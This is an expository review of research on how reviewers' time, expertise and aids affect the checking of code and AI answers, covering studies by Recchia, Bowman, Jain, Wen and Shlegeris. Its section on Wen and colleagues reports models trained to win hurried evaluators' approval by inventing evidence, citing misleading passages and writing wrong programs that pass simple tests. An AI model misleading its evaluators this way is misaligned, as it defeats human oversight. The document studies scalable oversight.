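Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed reviews of 371 programs in one data set and 246 in another. The developers used the Personal Software Process, which has them review their own work. Review speed affected the share of faults they removed, even after adjusting for the developers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less (at least 18 seconds per line), they found more than half of the faults in code and nearly two-thirds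 of those in designs. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which used data from courses in the same method, reports that reviews found 53% of design faults and argues that they improve quality at no net cost.

Careful reading therefore still misses many faults. Reading even more slowly would probably help less than the search law predicts, because a developer who reviews her own code may still have the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

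Workplace data show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. A CMCrossroads article, written by the maker of the review tool used, describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at the technology company Cisco. Reviewers found fewer faults per line when they read faster or had more code to read. But clean code is quick to read and contains few faults, so this result would appear even if speed did no harm. Kemerer and Paulk largely avoid this problem by measuring the share of faults removed, but their developers chose their own speed and may have been more careful in other ways when they went slowly.

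Controlled experiments on code review have mostly varied the reviewers' tools and measured the time taken rather than controlling it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists several. In one, 183 students completed 915 reviews, and game-like features in the tool did not affect the quality of their work. In another, 11 practitioners and students used a tool that analysed what else in the program a change could affect. They worked quickly and found more bugs. They gained more from better information than people usually gain from a little more time, as did the doctors who saw a language model's suggestions.

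### Twice the output and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44. Total changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

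| Review of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. People therefore did about as much detailed reviewing as before, and it covered a smaller share of the code. The total number of changes tripled, while the number that received no written human comment roughly quadrupled.

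The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other harms.

A reversal happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in 100 changes contain a serious fault, and that reviewers catch 30% of these faults instead of 60%. The faults they miss rise from 2 to 3.5 per 100 changes. If one in ten missed faults leads to a reversal, the reversal rate rises by only 0.15 percentage points, which is hard to detect among reversals for other reasons. Security weaknesses can stay hidden for years, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never lead to a reversal.

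Lighter human review may also have done little harm. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the reviews that disappeared may have been finding few faults. The reversal rate doesn't show whether either of these happened or hidden faults increased.

Researchers can also trace known faults back to the reviews that missed them. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) did this for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. It identified 516 reviews that had caught a security fault and 239 security faults that had escaped review. Comparing the two groups can show how the failed reviews differed, but the counts don't give a miss rate because nobody knows how many faults remain hidden. The most direct test would be to plant known faults in a sample of changes and count how many the reviewers find.

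### Time spent on AI-written code

Recent studies measure code reviewers' activity much better than the time they spend. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion and received about 9% more comments. But the 20% is elapsed time, which can include days of waiting, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent on the changes.

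*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46% on other changes. A second person consistently reviewed about 80% of non-AI changes, and the share for AI changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. Counting only whether a review took place would therefore have missed most of the decline. Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers pay less attention, or that AI tools write longer code with less to criticise in each line.

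Some studies find that AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds at their company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites evidence that many AI-written changes get no review at all, so the changes people discuss may not be typical.

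In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they spent on each. They ranked running the code or trying it out about one place higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. This is probably a good use of time, because testing can expose faults that reviewers miss when reading the code. The rankings don't show whether reviewers spent more total time on AI-written changes, and none of these studies measured how many minutes people spent reading.

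### When time runs out before a verdict

An evaluator who runs out of time still needs a rule for the items she hasn't settled. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 outputs are faulty. She can reach a verdict on 80 outputs with enough time, but on only 40 with half that time. Her verdicts are always correct, and she is as likely to reach one on a faulty output as on a sound one.

| Rule for unsettled outputs | Errors with enough time | Errors with half the time |
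|---|---|---|
| Pass unless she finds a fault | 2 faulty outputs pass | 6 faulty outputs pass |
| Refuse unless she finds it sound | 18 sound outputs refused | 54 sound outputs refused |

Halving the reviewer's time lowers her accuracy from 98% to 94% if she passes the outputs she hasn't settled, and from 82% to 46% if she refuses them. If she passes them, halving her time also triples the number of faulty outputs that get through. An unsettled output is nine times as likely to be sound as faulty, so refusing is the better choice if passing a faulty output does more than nine times as much harm as refusing a sound one. If only 1 output in 100 were faulty, passing it would have to do more than 99 times as much harm. Where delay does little harm, she could also hold unsettled outputs for someone with more time, which patent examiners can't do.

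The work each verdict takes may matter more than the official rule. A code change needs a reviewer's approval, but approving takes one click while objecting requires a written explanation, so a reviewer in a hurry has the same reason to approve as a patent examiner. Asking reviewers to record what they tested before approving would make the effort for the two verdicts more equal. Lack of time would then cause delays instead of unexamined approvals.

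Delays are at least visible, but they create pressure to relax the rule. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of changes took about 66 hours or more at the peak in 2025. Waiting times then fell, mainly because more changes skipped detailed human review. Changes that still received this review took longer than before the surge.

If weak patent applications often succeed, companies have a reason to file more of them. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that 50% more examination time could deter about 937 secondary drug applications a year, assuming that companies file in proportion to their chance of success. Training an AI system on hurried approvals could similarly lead it to produce more weak work.

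## People checking AI answers outside their expertise

Unlike patent examiners and code reviewers, people who check AI answers often don't know the field they are judging. They may have to decide whether an explanation of a legal rule or a surgical procedure is right when they could not have written it themselves. In the most detailed experiment on such people, participants had internet access and about 20 minutes for each answer. They became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

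### Twenty minutes of research per answer

Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to each judge 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation into Lojban, an invented language. Most participants had no professional experience in law or medicine.

A participant first moved a slider to show how likely she thought each answer was. She then read an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-4 that argued for one of the answers, and moved the slider again. She knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Finally, she researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI systems, and moved the slider again.

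An answer counted as right if the participant ended up giving the correct option more than a 50% chance. Participants who saw only the AI's answer scored 74%, and those who also got AI-written suggestions for their research scored 73%. Someone who accepted every AI answer without research would have scored 75%, so roughly 1,700 hours of research did not improve accuracy.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers and also averaged 73%. This group was small and not randomly chosen, so the true average for such people could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 points among people who saw only the AI's answer. The smaller spread suggests that most people who saw the AI's answers followed them.

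The two best of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answers. The two worst scored 50% and 58%. Since some people could answer most of these questions with a web browser, a shortage of time can't fully explain the others' errors. The best two may have searched more skilfully or already known more.

Unaided research is still useful when the researcher and the AI score equally well. If an unaided researcher is right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 62% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers will be right. An expert could concentrate on the other 38%. In practice, their errors would overlap more than independent errors do. But evaluators who see the AI's answer first and follow it lose most of the benefit of having two separate answers to compare.

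### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues plotted participants' confidence at each step, and their published averages are enough to estimate that confidence as a percentage. The table shows these estimates for people who saw the AI's answer without the research suggestions. The estimates assume that participants started at 50% confidence and found right and wrong answers equally convincing on first reading.

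| Moment | Confidence in the AI's right answers | Confidence in the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 50% | 50% |
| After reading it | 69% | 69% |
| After about 20 minutes of research | 88% | 78% |

The percentages are rough, but the plots also show that participants became more confident in wrong answers after the research. Their average confidence in the AI's answers was slightly too low before the research, but by the end it was about 85%, when only 75% of them were right.

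The research was somewhat useful because confidence rose more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. A supervisor with time to recheck a few answers could start with the ones evaluators were least sure of. But confidence stayed well above 50% in both cases, which is why the research could change people's confidence without improving their verdicts.

### Searching for errors and finding none

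Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing trust in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to give it too much weight. The participants' written explanations support this. Recchia and colleagues report that people often looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and took this as a sign that it was right. One participant reasoned this way and put 100% confidence in a wrong answer. Another struggled to understand a legal question and sided with the AI because it was usually right, which is closer to deference than to confirmation bias.

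When an evaluator searches for errors in an answer and finds none, that is some evidence that the answer is right, and the evidence is stronger if her search would have exposed a wrong answer more often. Suppose that she exposes one wrong answer in five and never doubts a right one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, finding no error should raise her confidence from 75% to 79%. To justify 85% confidence, she would have to expose nearly half of the wrong answers.

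Her average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 63%, because it would drop to zero for the ones she found to be wrong. But the participants' confidence in wrong answers went up. Either they trusted weak searches too much, or the pages they found misled them, as unreliable search results can mislead people checking false news. For instance, a page on the general rule about hearsay may seem to confirm an answer that is wrong because of an exception.

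The research may not have caused all of the rise in confidence, since people can become surer just by answering the same question again. Oskamp's experiment did not rule this out either.

Participants became more confident in wrong answers after their research, with or without a bonus for right ones. The first 67 participants earned $17.50 per question whatever they answered. The other 39 also got $15 for nearly every question they answered correctly. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, accuracy was 74% with and without the bonus. Among those who also got suggestions, it was 75% with the bonus and 72% without it.

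These figures do not isolate the effect of the money, because the second group also got new instructions and people were not randomly assigned to it. The new instructions let people stop early or research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did the latter. In Enke and colleagues' study, students did work longer for a large bonus, though it helped on only one kind of problem.

The research suggestions did not help much either. For each item, the same AI suggested six questions that might expose mistakes in its answer. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Non-experts can't easily tell which suggestions are useful, and may spend their 20 minutes on the others.

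### Questioning the AI instead of searching the web

In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people could check answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, only by talking to it. Each participant discussed four questions with the model, whose answer to exactly one of them was wrong. The instructions allowed participants to spend more than ten minutes on a question, but the median was about seven minutes. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%.

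Recchia and colleagues found that participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) in which the model's own answer was wrong. Combined with the overall accuracy, this count implies that participants failed to accept about 103 of the model's 576 right answers (18%). The 72 corrections overstate participants' skill at finding errors, because in 20 of those cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

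At these rates, checking improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 68% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, an evaluator who corrected wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rates would be right 80% of the time, 15 points worse than if she accepted everything. People would probably object less often to a better AI. But as an AI makes fewer mistakes, evaluators have fewer to catch and more right answers to wrongly reject.

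Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who read the arguments did clearly better on the questions where the model was wrong, perhaps because the arguments made them take the other answer seriously.

More time would probably have helped these participants only a little. They lacked knowledge of law, medicine and Lojban, and their only source was the system they were checking. Many who corrected it did so by getting it to contradict itself, which won't work on an AI that makes the same mistake consistently.

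People reached 71% accuracy in 7 minutes in one experiment and 74% in 20 minutes in another. The two experiments used different AI models, participants and sources of information, so the 3-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the extra 13 minutes.

### When people and an assistant beat either alone

An earlier experiment was much more encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems in a way that keeps working when they outperform their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, they had people answer four-option questions with and without a chatbot. One group answered specialised exam questions with no time limit. Another had five minutes for each question about a long story that would take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

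| | Exam questions, no time limit | Story questions, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% right, 54% confident | 49% right, 38% confident |
| Chatbot alone | 57% right | 59% right |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting | 66% right | 67% right |
| People with the chatbot | 75% right, 80% confident | 77% right, 75% confident |

People using the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone, even when it had the best prompting. They scored 18 points higher on the exam questions and 28 points higher on the stories than they did unaided. On the exam questions, their average confidence went from 3 points below their accuracy to 5 points above it, a mild version of what happened to Recchia's participants.

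The experiment was small, with four participants behind each row for people. Bowman and colleagues left out the strongest person in each of the two groups, who had beaten the chatbot without help. They wanted to study people who lacked something the chatbot could supply, but leaving these two out also made it harder to see when the chatbot was no help. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which people supervising AI usually can't. This feedback seems to have made little difference, since their accuracy with the chatbot improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

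People could score highly on the exam questions without much skill at checking. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to right answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong ones. A second dataset, collected with a stronger chatbot, showed the same pattern.

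The shorter conversations are weak evidence because of the selection problem. A simple calculation supports the suggestion better. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 57%, like the unaided participants. If she instead accepts the chatbot's answer whenever she doesn't know, and it is right 57% of the time on those questions too, she will score about 76%, close to the 75% scored by participants who used the chatbot.

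This strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiments, participants knew little about the questions and the AI knew more, so they had almost nothing to add. As AI systems learn more, evaluators will be in that position more often.

The same calculation predicts 72% for the story questions, but participants scored 77%, and accuracy was no lower in longer conversations. Participants checked the chatbot's answers by asking it for a quotation from the story, finding the quotation with a keyword search and reading the lines around it. They could all understand the story but didn't have time to read it, so the chatbot helped when it pointed them to the right paragraph.

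### Too little time to read

Time matters far more when the evaluator can find the answer by reading. The story questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a question set built using a strict time limit. Its passages are up to 6,000 words long and include magazine articles as well as fiction. Workers saw a question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and 5 more to choose.

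With this time limit, workers got 48% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Without a limit, workers from the same pool gave the accepted answer 91% of the time. That figure is slightly too high because their own votes helped decide which answer was accepted, but a majority vote among people who had no part in that decision reached 93.5%. Pang and colleagues did not randomly assign the limit, but the gap is large and the workers and questions were largely the same, so there is little doubt that extra time helped.

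With practice, people's accuracy in the 45 seconds also rose, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search. The questions probably did not become easier, since writers earned a bonus for each one that most hurried workers got wrong.

Accuracy on this task may improve little with extra time until evaluators have enough to finish reading the passage, and then rise steeply. Bowman's participants had five minutes per question and scored only 49% unaided, or about 57% with the excluded participant included. They were different people working for different pay, so the comparison is loose. But five minutes is still too short to read most of the passages, and many questions require understanding a large part of the text.

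Workers without a time limit took 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage and answer 20 questions about it, or 2.5 to 3 minutes per question, including the reading. An AI developer could save time in the same way by having one evaluator check several answers about the same document, instead of having several people each read it.

### Answers trained to pass a quick check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after they were trained to win the approval of evaluators who are short of time. In one task, 35 experienced readers answered questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. They had three minutes per question to choose between two answers, one of which the model argued for. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

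The training used three kinds of reward. For the stories, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and another on the preferences of chatbot users in general. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Misses, before and after training |
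|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 43% to 59% | 41% to 65% |
| Stories, general preferences | 41% to 48% | 47% to 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31% to 46% | 30% to 48% |

The training barely made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the training. They also became certain of more wrong answers. The trained models invented supporting evidence more convincingly, picked misleading passages from the story and contradicted themselves less.

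Less effort can't explain the drop. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their results do not show how many errors more time would have prevented.

Lack of time was probably the main problem on the story questions. People who read the whole passage usually find the right answer, and they would be able to notice invented evidence. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer might still make them more likely to accept it, but nobody tested this.

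The programming evaluators needed better tests more than they needed more time. Training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests, so its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Someone who spent an hour writing more tests of the same kind could easily be fooled again. Large or unusual inputs might expose the fault in a few minutes, but only if the evaluator thought to try them.

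Models have become far more capable since these experiments. The models had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in Wen and colleagues' work and 52 billion in Bowman and colleagues'. Stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes and answer questions that fewer people understand. Evaluators are therefore more likely to lack knowledge as well as time, as Recchia's participants did.

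### Short debates between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Ideally, each points out the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and claims about little-known developments in science and technology. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each spoke three times and was asked to use at most 100 words each time, so a whole debate takes a few minutes to read.

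The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. About half of the judges began with a true belief about the topic and half with a false one, so the starting score should have been near 50%. The low start may be partly chance. In a comparison group, where a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51% before, 49% after). When the researchers combined several judges' votes and weighted some more than others, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

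*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports similar results for claims about COVID-19. Debates raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser tended to make judges more confident, whether they were right or wrong.

Debates seem to address the weakness in Recchia's experiment, where people looked for a contradiction and did not find one, because the opponent in a debate points it out. But the single advisers in these studies were right only half the time, so a judge who always believed them would score 50%. A judge who always believed an AI that is right 75% of the time would score 75%, which is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any method made human judges more accurate than they were when a leading model chose its own answer and argued for it.

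A score of 57.6% is also too low to rely on one person's verdict. The debates taught the judges a little about topics they didn't know. It is unclear whether longer debates would teach them more, because Carro and colleagues gave every debate the same number of turns. Developers can also use debates to train models, and Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that this makes a model less likely to exploit flaws in its reward.

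### The missing comparison of time limits

Searches for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no randomized experiment comparing several time limits for people judging AI outputs. The closest experiments compare how much people rely on AI advice with and without time pressure, and their results conflict. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people assessed tissue samples with an AI's help. Their average score for reliance on the AI was 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's.

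Both results are plausible. Someone in a hurry may copy the AI because she has no time to think of an alternative, while someone who has already decided on an answer needs time to change her mind. Neither result shows whether extra time improves accuracy, because relying more on an AI raises accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong.

The same two-sided effect appears when people choose how long to take. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer to decide were more likely to reject wrong advice from an AI, but also more likely to reject right advice. The selection problem applies here too, since people may take longer when they already doubt the advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the most persuasive explanations slowed people down a lot but hardly changed their accuracy. Much of the extra trust that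 explanations produced was in wrong predictions. An evaluator who spends a long time on an AI answer may be checking it or just reading its arguments.

Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether more time helps or harms evaluators whose first belief is wrong. An experiment could randomly assign people 5, 20 or 60 minutes to check the same set of AI answers, and record misses, false alarms and confidence separately. It would also need a group that rates each answer twice without doing any research, to show how much confidence grows from repetition alone.

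## Fact-checkers with an AI assistant, and how to divide their hours

A developer who wants more reliable checks of AI answers can pay raters to work longer, give them an AI assistant, or ask several raters and take the majority verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind that bear on all three options. Raters took longer with every kind of AI help, but only one kind made them clearly more accurate. A majority vote among about five raters also fell well short of the accuracy that five independent raters would achieve.

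### Leaving the easy sentences to the AI

The raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. The raters came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, and had no special training in fact-checking. They worked in paid one-hour sessions, could search the web, and were told to put quality before quantity.

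The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out exact quotations, explains what they imply, and gives an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common remaining verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

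In the first wave of the study, unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right about only 60.5%, while a majority vote of the raters was right about 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone.

This division also saves a lot of human time. The 280 doubtful sentences are 15% of the total but contain nearly half of the AI's errors. On the other 85%, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human vote did worse, so human checks there would have lowered accuracy. The 1.6-point gain may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

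### Nine kinds of help

In the second wave, ten groups of raters each worked under a different condition. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected from them. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's evidence and reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw a one-turn debate between two AI outputs. The table gives raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for five of the conditions.

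| Help | All doubtful sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives 69.3% for raters without help in one caption, but its statistical analysis uses 67.3%, which fits the breakdown in the last two columns.

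All nine kinds of help made raters slower. Raters who saw only search results took the longest, yet their accuracy hardly changed. Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that raised accuracy significantly. It also slowed raters a lot, perhaps because they opened the linked pages. Reading relevant quotations seems to have been a better use of time than reading everything the search returned.

Even this 6-point gain is uncertain. If none of the nine kinds of help made any difference, chance would still produce at least one result this strong, in either direction, about one time in five.

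Showing raters the AI's reasoning together with its verdict made them 15 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to over-reliance, which also appeared when raters saw the verdict with only a confidence score. Quoted evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

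The debate neither helped nor misled raters much. It was twice as long as the next longest kind of help, so many raters may have ignored it.

### Bonuses, practice and a slower pace

In a further test, raters could double their pay for the session by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus slowed them down, with or without AI help, but did not detectably raise their overall accuracy, which went from 67.3% to 68.9% for unaided raters and from 73.3% to 72.4% for those with quoted evidence. Unaided raters improved from 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI got wrong, though this result was barely significant. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the AI. The students tested by Enke and colleagues also worked longer for money and usually did little better.

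In a third wave, open to everyone who had taken part before, unaided raters were 82.7% accurate across all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Quoted evidence no longer helped. Showing raters everything the AI produced, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Raters also worked more slowly in the third wave, completing about 13 sentences an hour (roughly 4.6 minutes each), compared with 25 an hour (roughly 2.4 minutes each) in the first. Doubling the time adds 3 to 5 points in the worked example for the laboratory curve, so the slower pace might explain around half of the 7.6-point improvement.

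The study can't separate this effect from practice. Many third-wave raters had done the task before, some of them for other research teams, and those who came back may have been better raters from the start. The pace of 13 an hour also includes raters with AI help, which slows people down, so unaided raters may have been faster. To tell the causes apart, researchers would need to test experienced raters at the first wave's pace or new raters at the third wave's pace.

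Practice alone would probably not have slowed people down. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelling the sentiment of tweets sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9. Their agreement with one another held steady during the largest speed-up and fell sharply only after their pace had levelled off.

### Why five judges were not right 90% of the time

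If five judges are each right 75.1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be right on 90% of items. The first wave collected an average of 5.3 ratings per sentence, but the majority verdict was right only 80.6% of the time. An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the same vote without explaining the difference. On either figure, voting raised accuracy much less than it would have if the judges' errors were independent.

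Judges' errors are not independent when some sentences are harder than others or mislead most people. In every row of the next table, an average judge is right 75% of the time, but the errors fall on different sentences from row to row.

| Sentences | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | Very many judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge has a 75% chance on every sentence | 75% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
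| Half are obvious and half are pure guesswork | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Three-quarters are fairly easy (90%) and a quarter are misleading (30%) | 75% | 78% | 78% | 75% |

Voting doesn't improve accuracy in the second row because everyone is already right on the obvious sentences, and a majority vote among guesses is no more accurate than a single guess. In the third row, voting among a few judges corrects individual mistakes on the easy sentences. But a larger panel is also more likely to reach the wrong verdict on the misleading ones, which eventually cancels the gain. The real vote's accuracy of 80.6% is close to the results in this row.

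Other causes may have contributed. Some sentences had fewer than five ratings, and a tied vote counted as "inaccurate". The trained fact-checkers may also have made a few mistakes, so some votes scored as wrong may have been correct. But the third wave shows a similar shortfall. Voting there raised accuracy from 82.7% to 85.8%, with about 3.6 ratings per sentence, whereas three independent judges would have reached 92%.

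These figures allow a rough comparison between more judges and longer judgments. Five first-wave ratings together took about 13 minutes and gave 80.6% or 84.7% accuracy, while one third-wave rating took about 5 minutes and gave 82.7%. The comparison suggests that a developer should find out how much raters' errors overlap before paying for a fifth opinion. It doesn't prove that slower judgments are a better use of time, because practice and selection account for some of the third-wave rating's advantage.

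### More opinions or more items

A developer can also spend the money on new items instead of more opinions on the same ones. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this on three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. The aim was to predict how a whole panel would vote. A second extra vote on the same item improved the predictions about a third as much as the first. In all 15 budget comparisons, spreading votes evenly over the items did better than concentrating them on fewer items.

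Spreading the budget over more items works less well when single labels are unreliable. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from deliberately corrupted labels. The more errors the labels contained, the more it helped to relabel old examples. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that favours labelling new items when the budget is large enough, at least for certain kinds of two-way comparison.

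The right choice also depends on what the verdicts are for. If they are used to compare two AI systems or train a new one, random errors in individual verdicts partly cancel out over thousands of items. But verdicts on other programs don't help a reviewer decide whether one particular program is safe to run.

### Fewer and more expensive labels

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris treats time per item as the main problem in supervising AI. He argues that people could understand most things an AI system does if they spent long enough on each. But the system acts too often for that, so the developer has to limit the time spent on each action, and that limit determines how subtle a fault people can catch. On this view, a good oversight method gives the same quality for fewer human hours.

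Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput, the number of verdicts a budget can buy, from latency, the delay before each verdict arrives. Hiring more reviewers increases throughput, but it doesn't shorten an AI agent's hour-long wait for approval.

Shlegeris's argument fits story questions and code better than it fits the legal questions in Recchia and colleagues' study, which non-experts might have needed months of training to judge. He accepts that some actions may be too subtle to evaluate on any realistic budget, but expects a very thorough investigation to be enough for the first dangerous systems.

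He predicts that developers may come to prefer far fewer, far more expensive labels if larger models learn more from each one. Mallen and Belrose found some support for this when they trained models on multiple-choice exam questions. As few as 256 good labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, while even 1,024 did not reliably do so for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepts, so cheap, poor labels were not the better choice at any budget. This is weak evidence about size alone, because OpenAI's training methods also differed and the models may already have known these subjects.

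Large numbers of labels can also add little. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs of AI answers, each with the preferred answer marked. Adding 12 million of these pairs without checking them did not produce a better reward model than a small, carefully chosen starting set. In the method that did work, people verified a small number of pairs, spending 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each, and language models labeled the rest by following those examples. The human raters had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it, so the extra time gave them new evidence.

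The harm done by wrong labels depends on which answers they reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a model that learns from a checker's verdicts on its answers. What the model learns depends on the share of right answers the checker approves minus the share of wrong answers the checker approves. While this difference is positive, errors mostly slow learning. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. A human checker who approves everything scores zero. The hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment may have scored below zero, since they did worse than chance on answers from a model trained to persuade them.

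*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more pessimistic results. When half of the training labels were wrong, five improved training algorithms did no better than the standard one, and all did worse than training on clean data. On hard competition mathematics, performance began to collapse after 400 training steps. Such errors may do more than slow learning down, because the model is graded against the same wrong answer every time it attempts the problem. Hurried raters who all accept the same fluently worded mistake would produce errors of this kind.

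### The best time to spend on one answer

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long someone should check an AI's draft before using it. A fraction q of drafts contain an error. By Koopman's search law, an error is still hidden after t minutes with probability exp(−t/k), where k is the mean time needed to find it. Repairing an error she finds costs R minutes. An error she misses costs c minutes later, often to someone else. The expected total cost, in minutes, is

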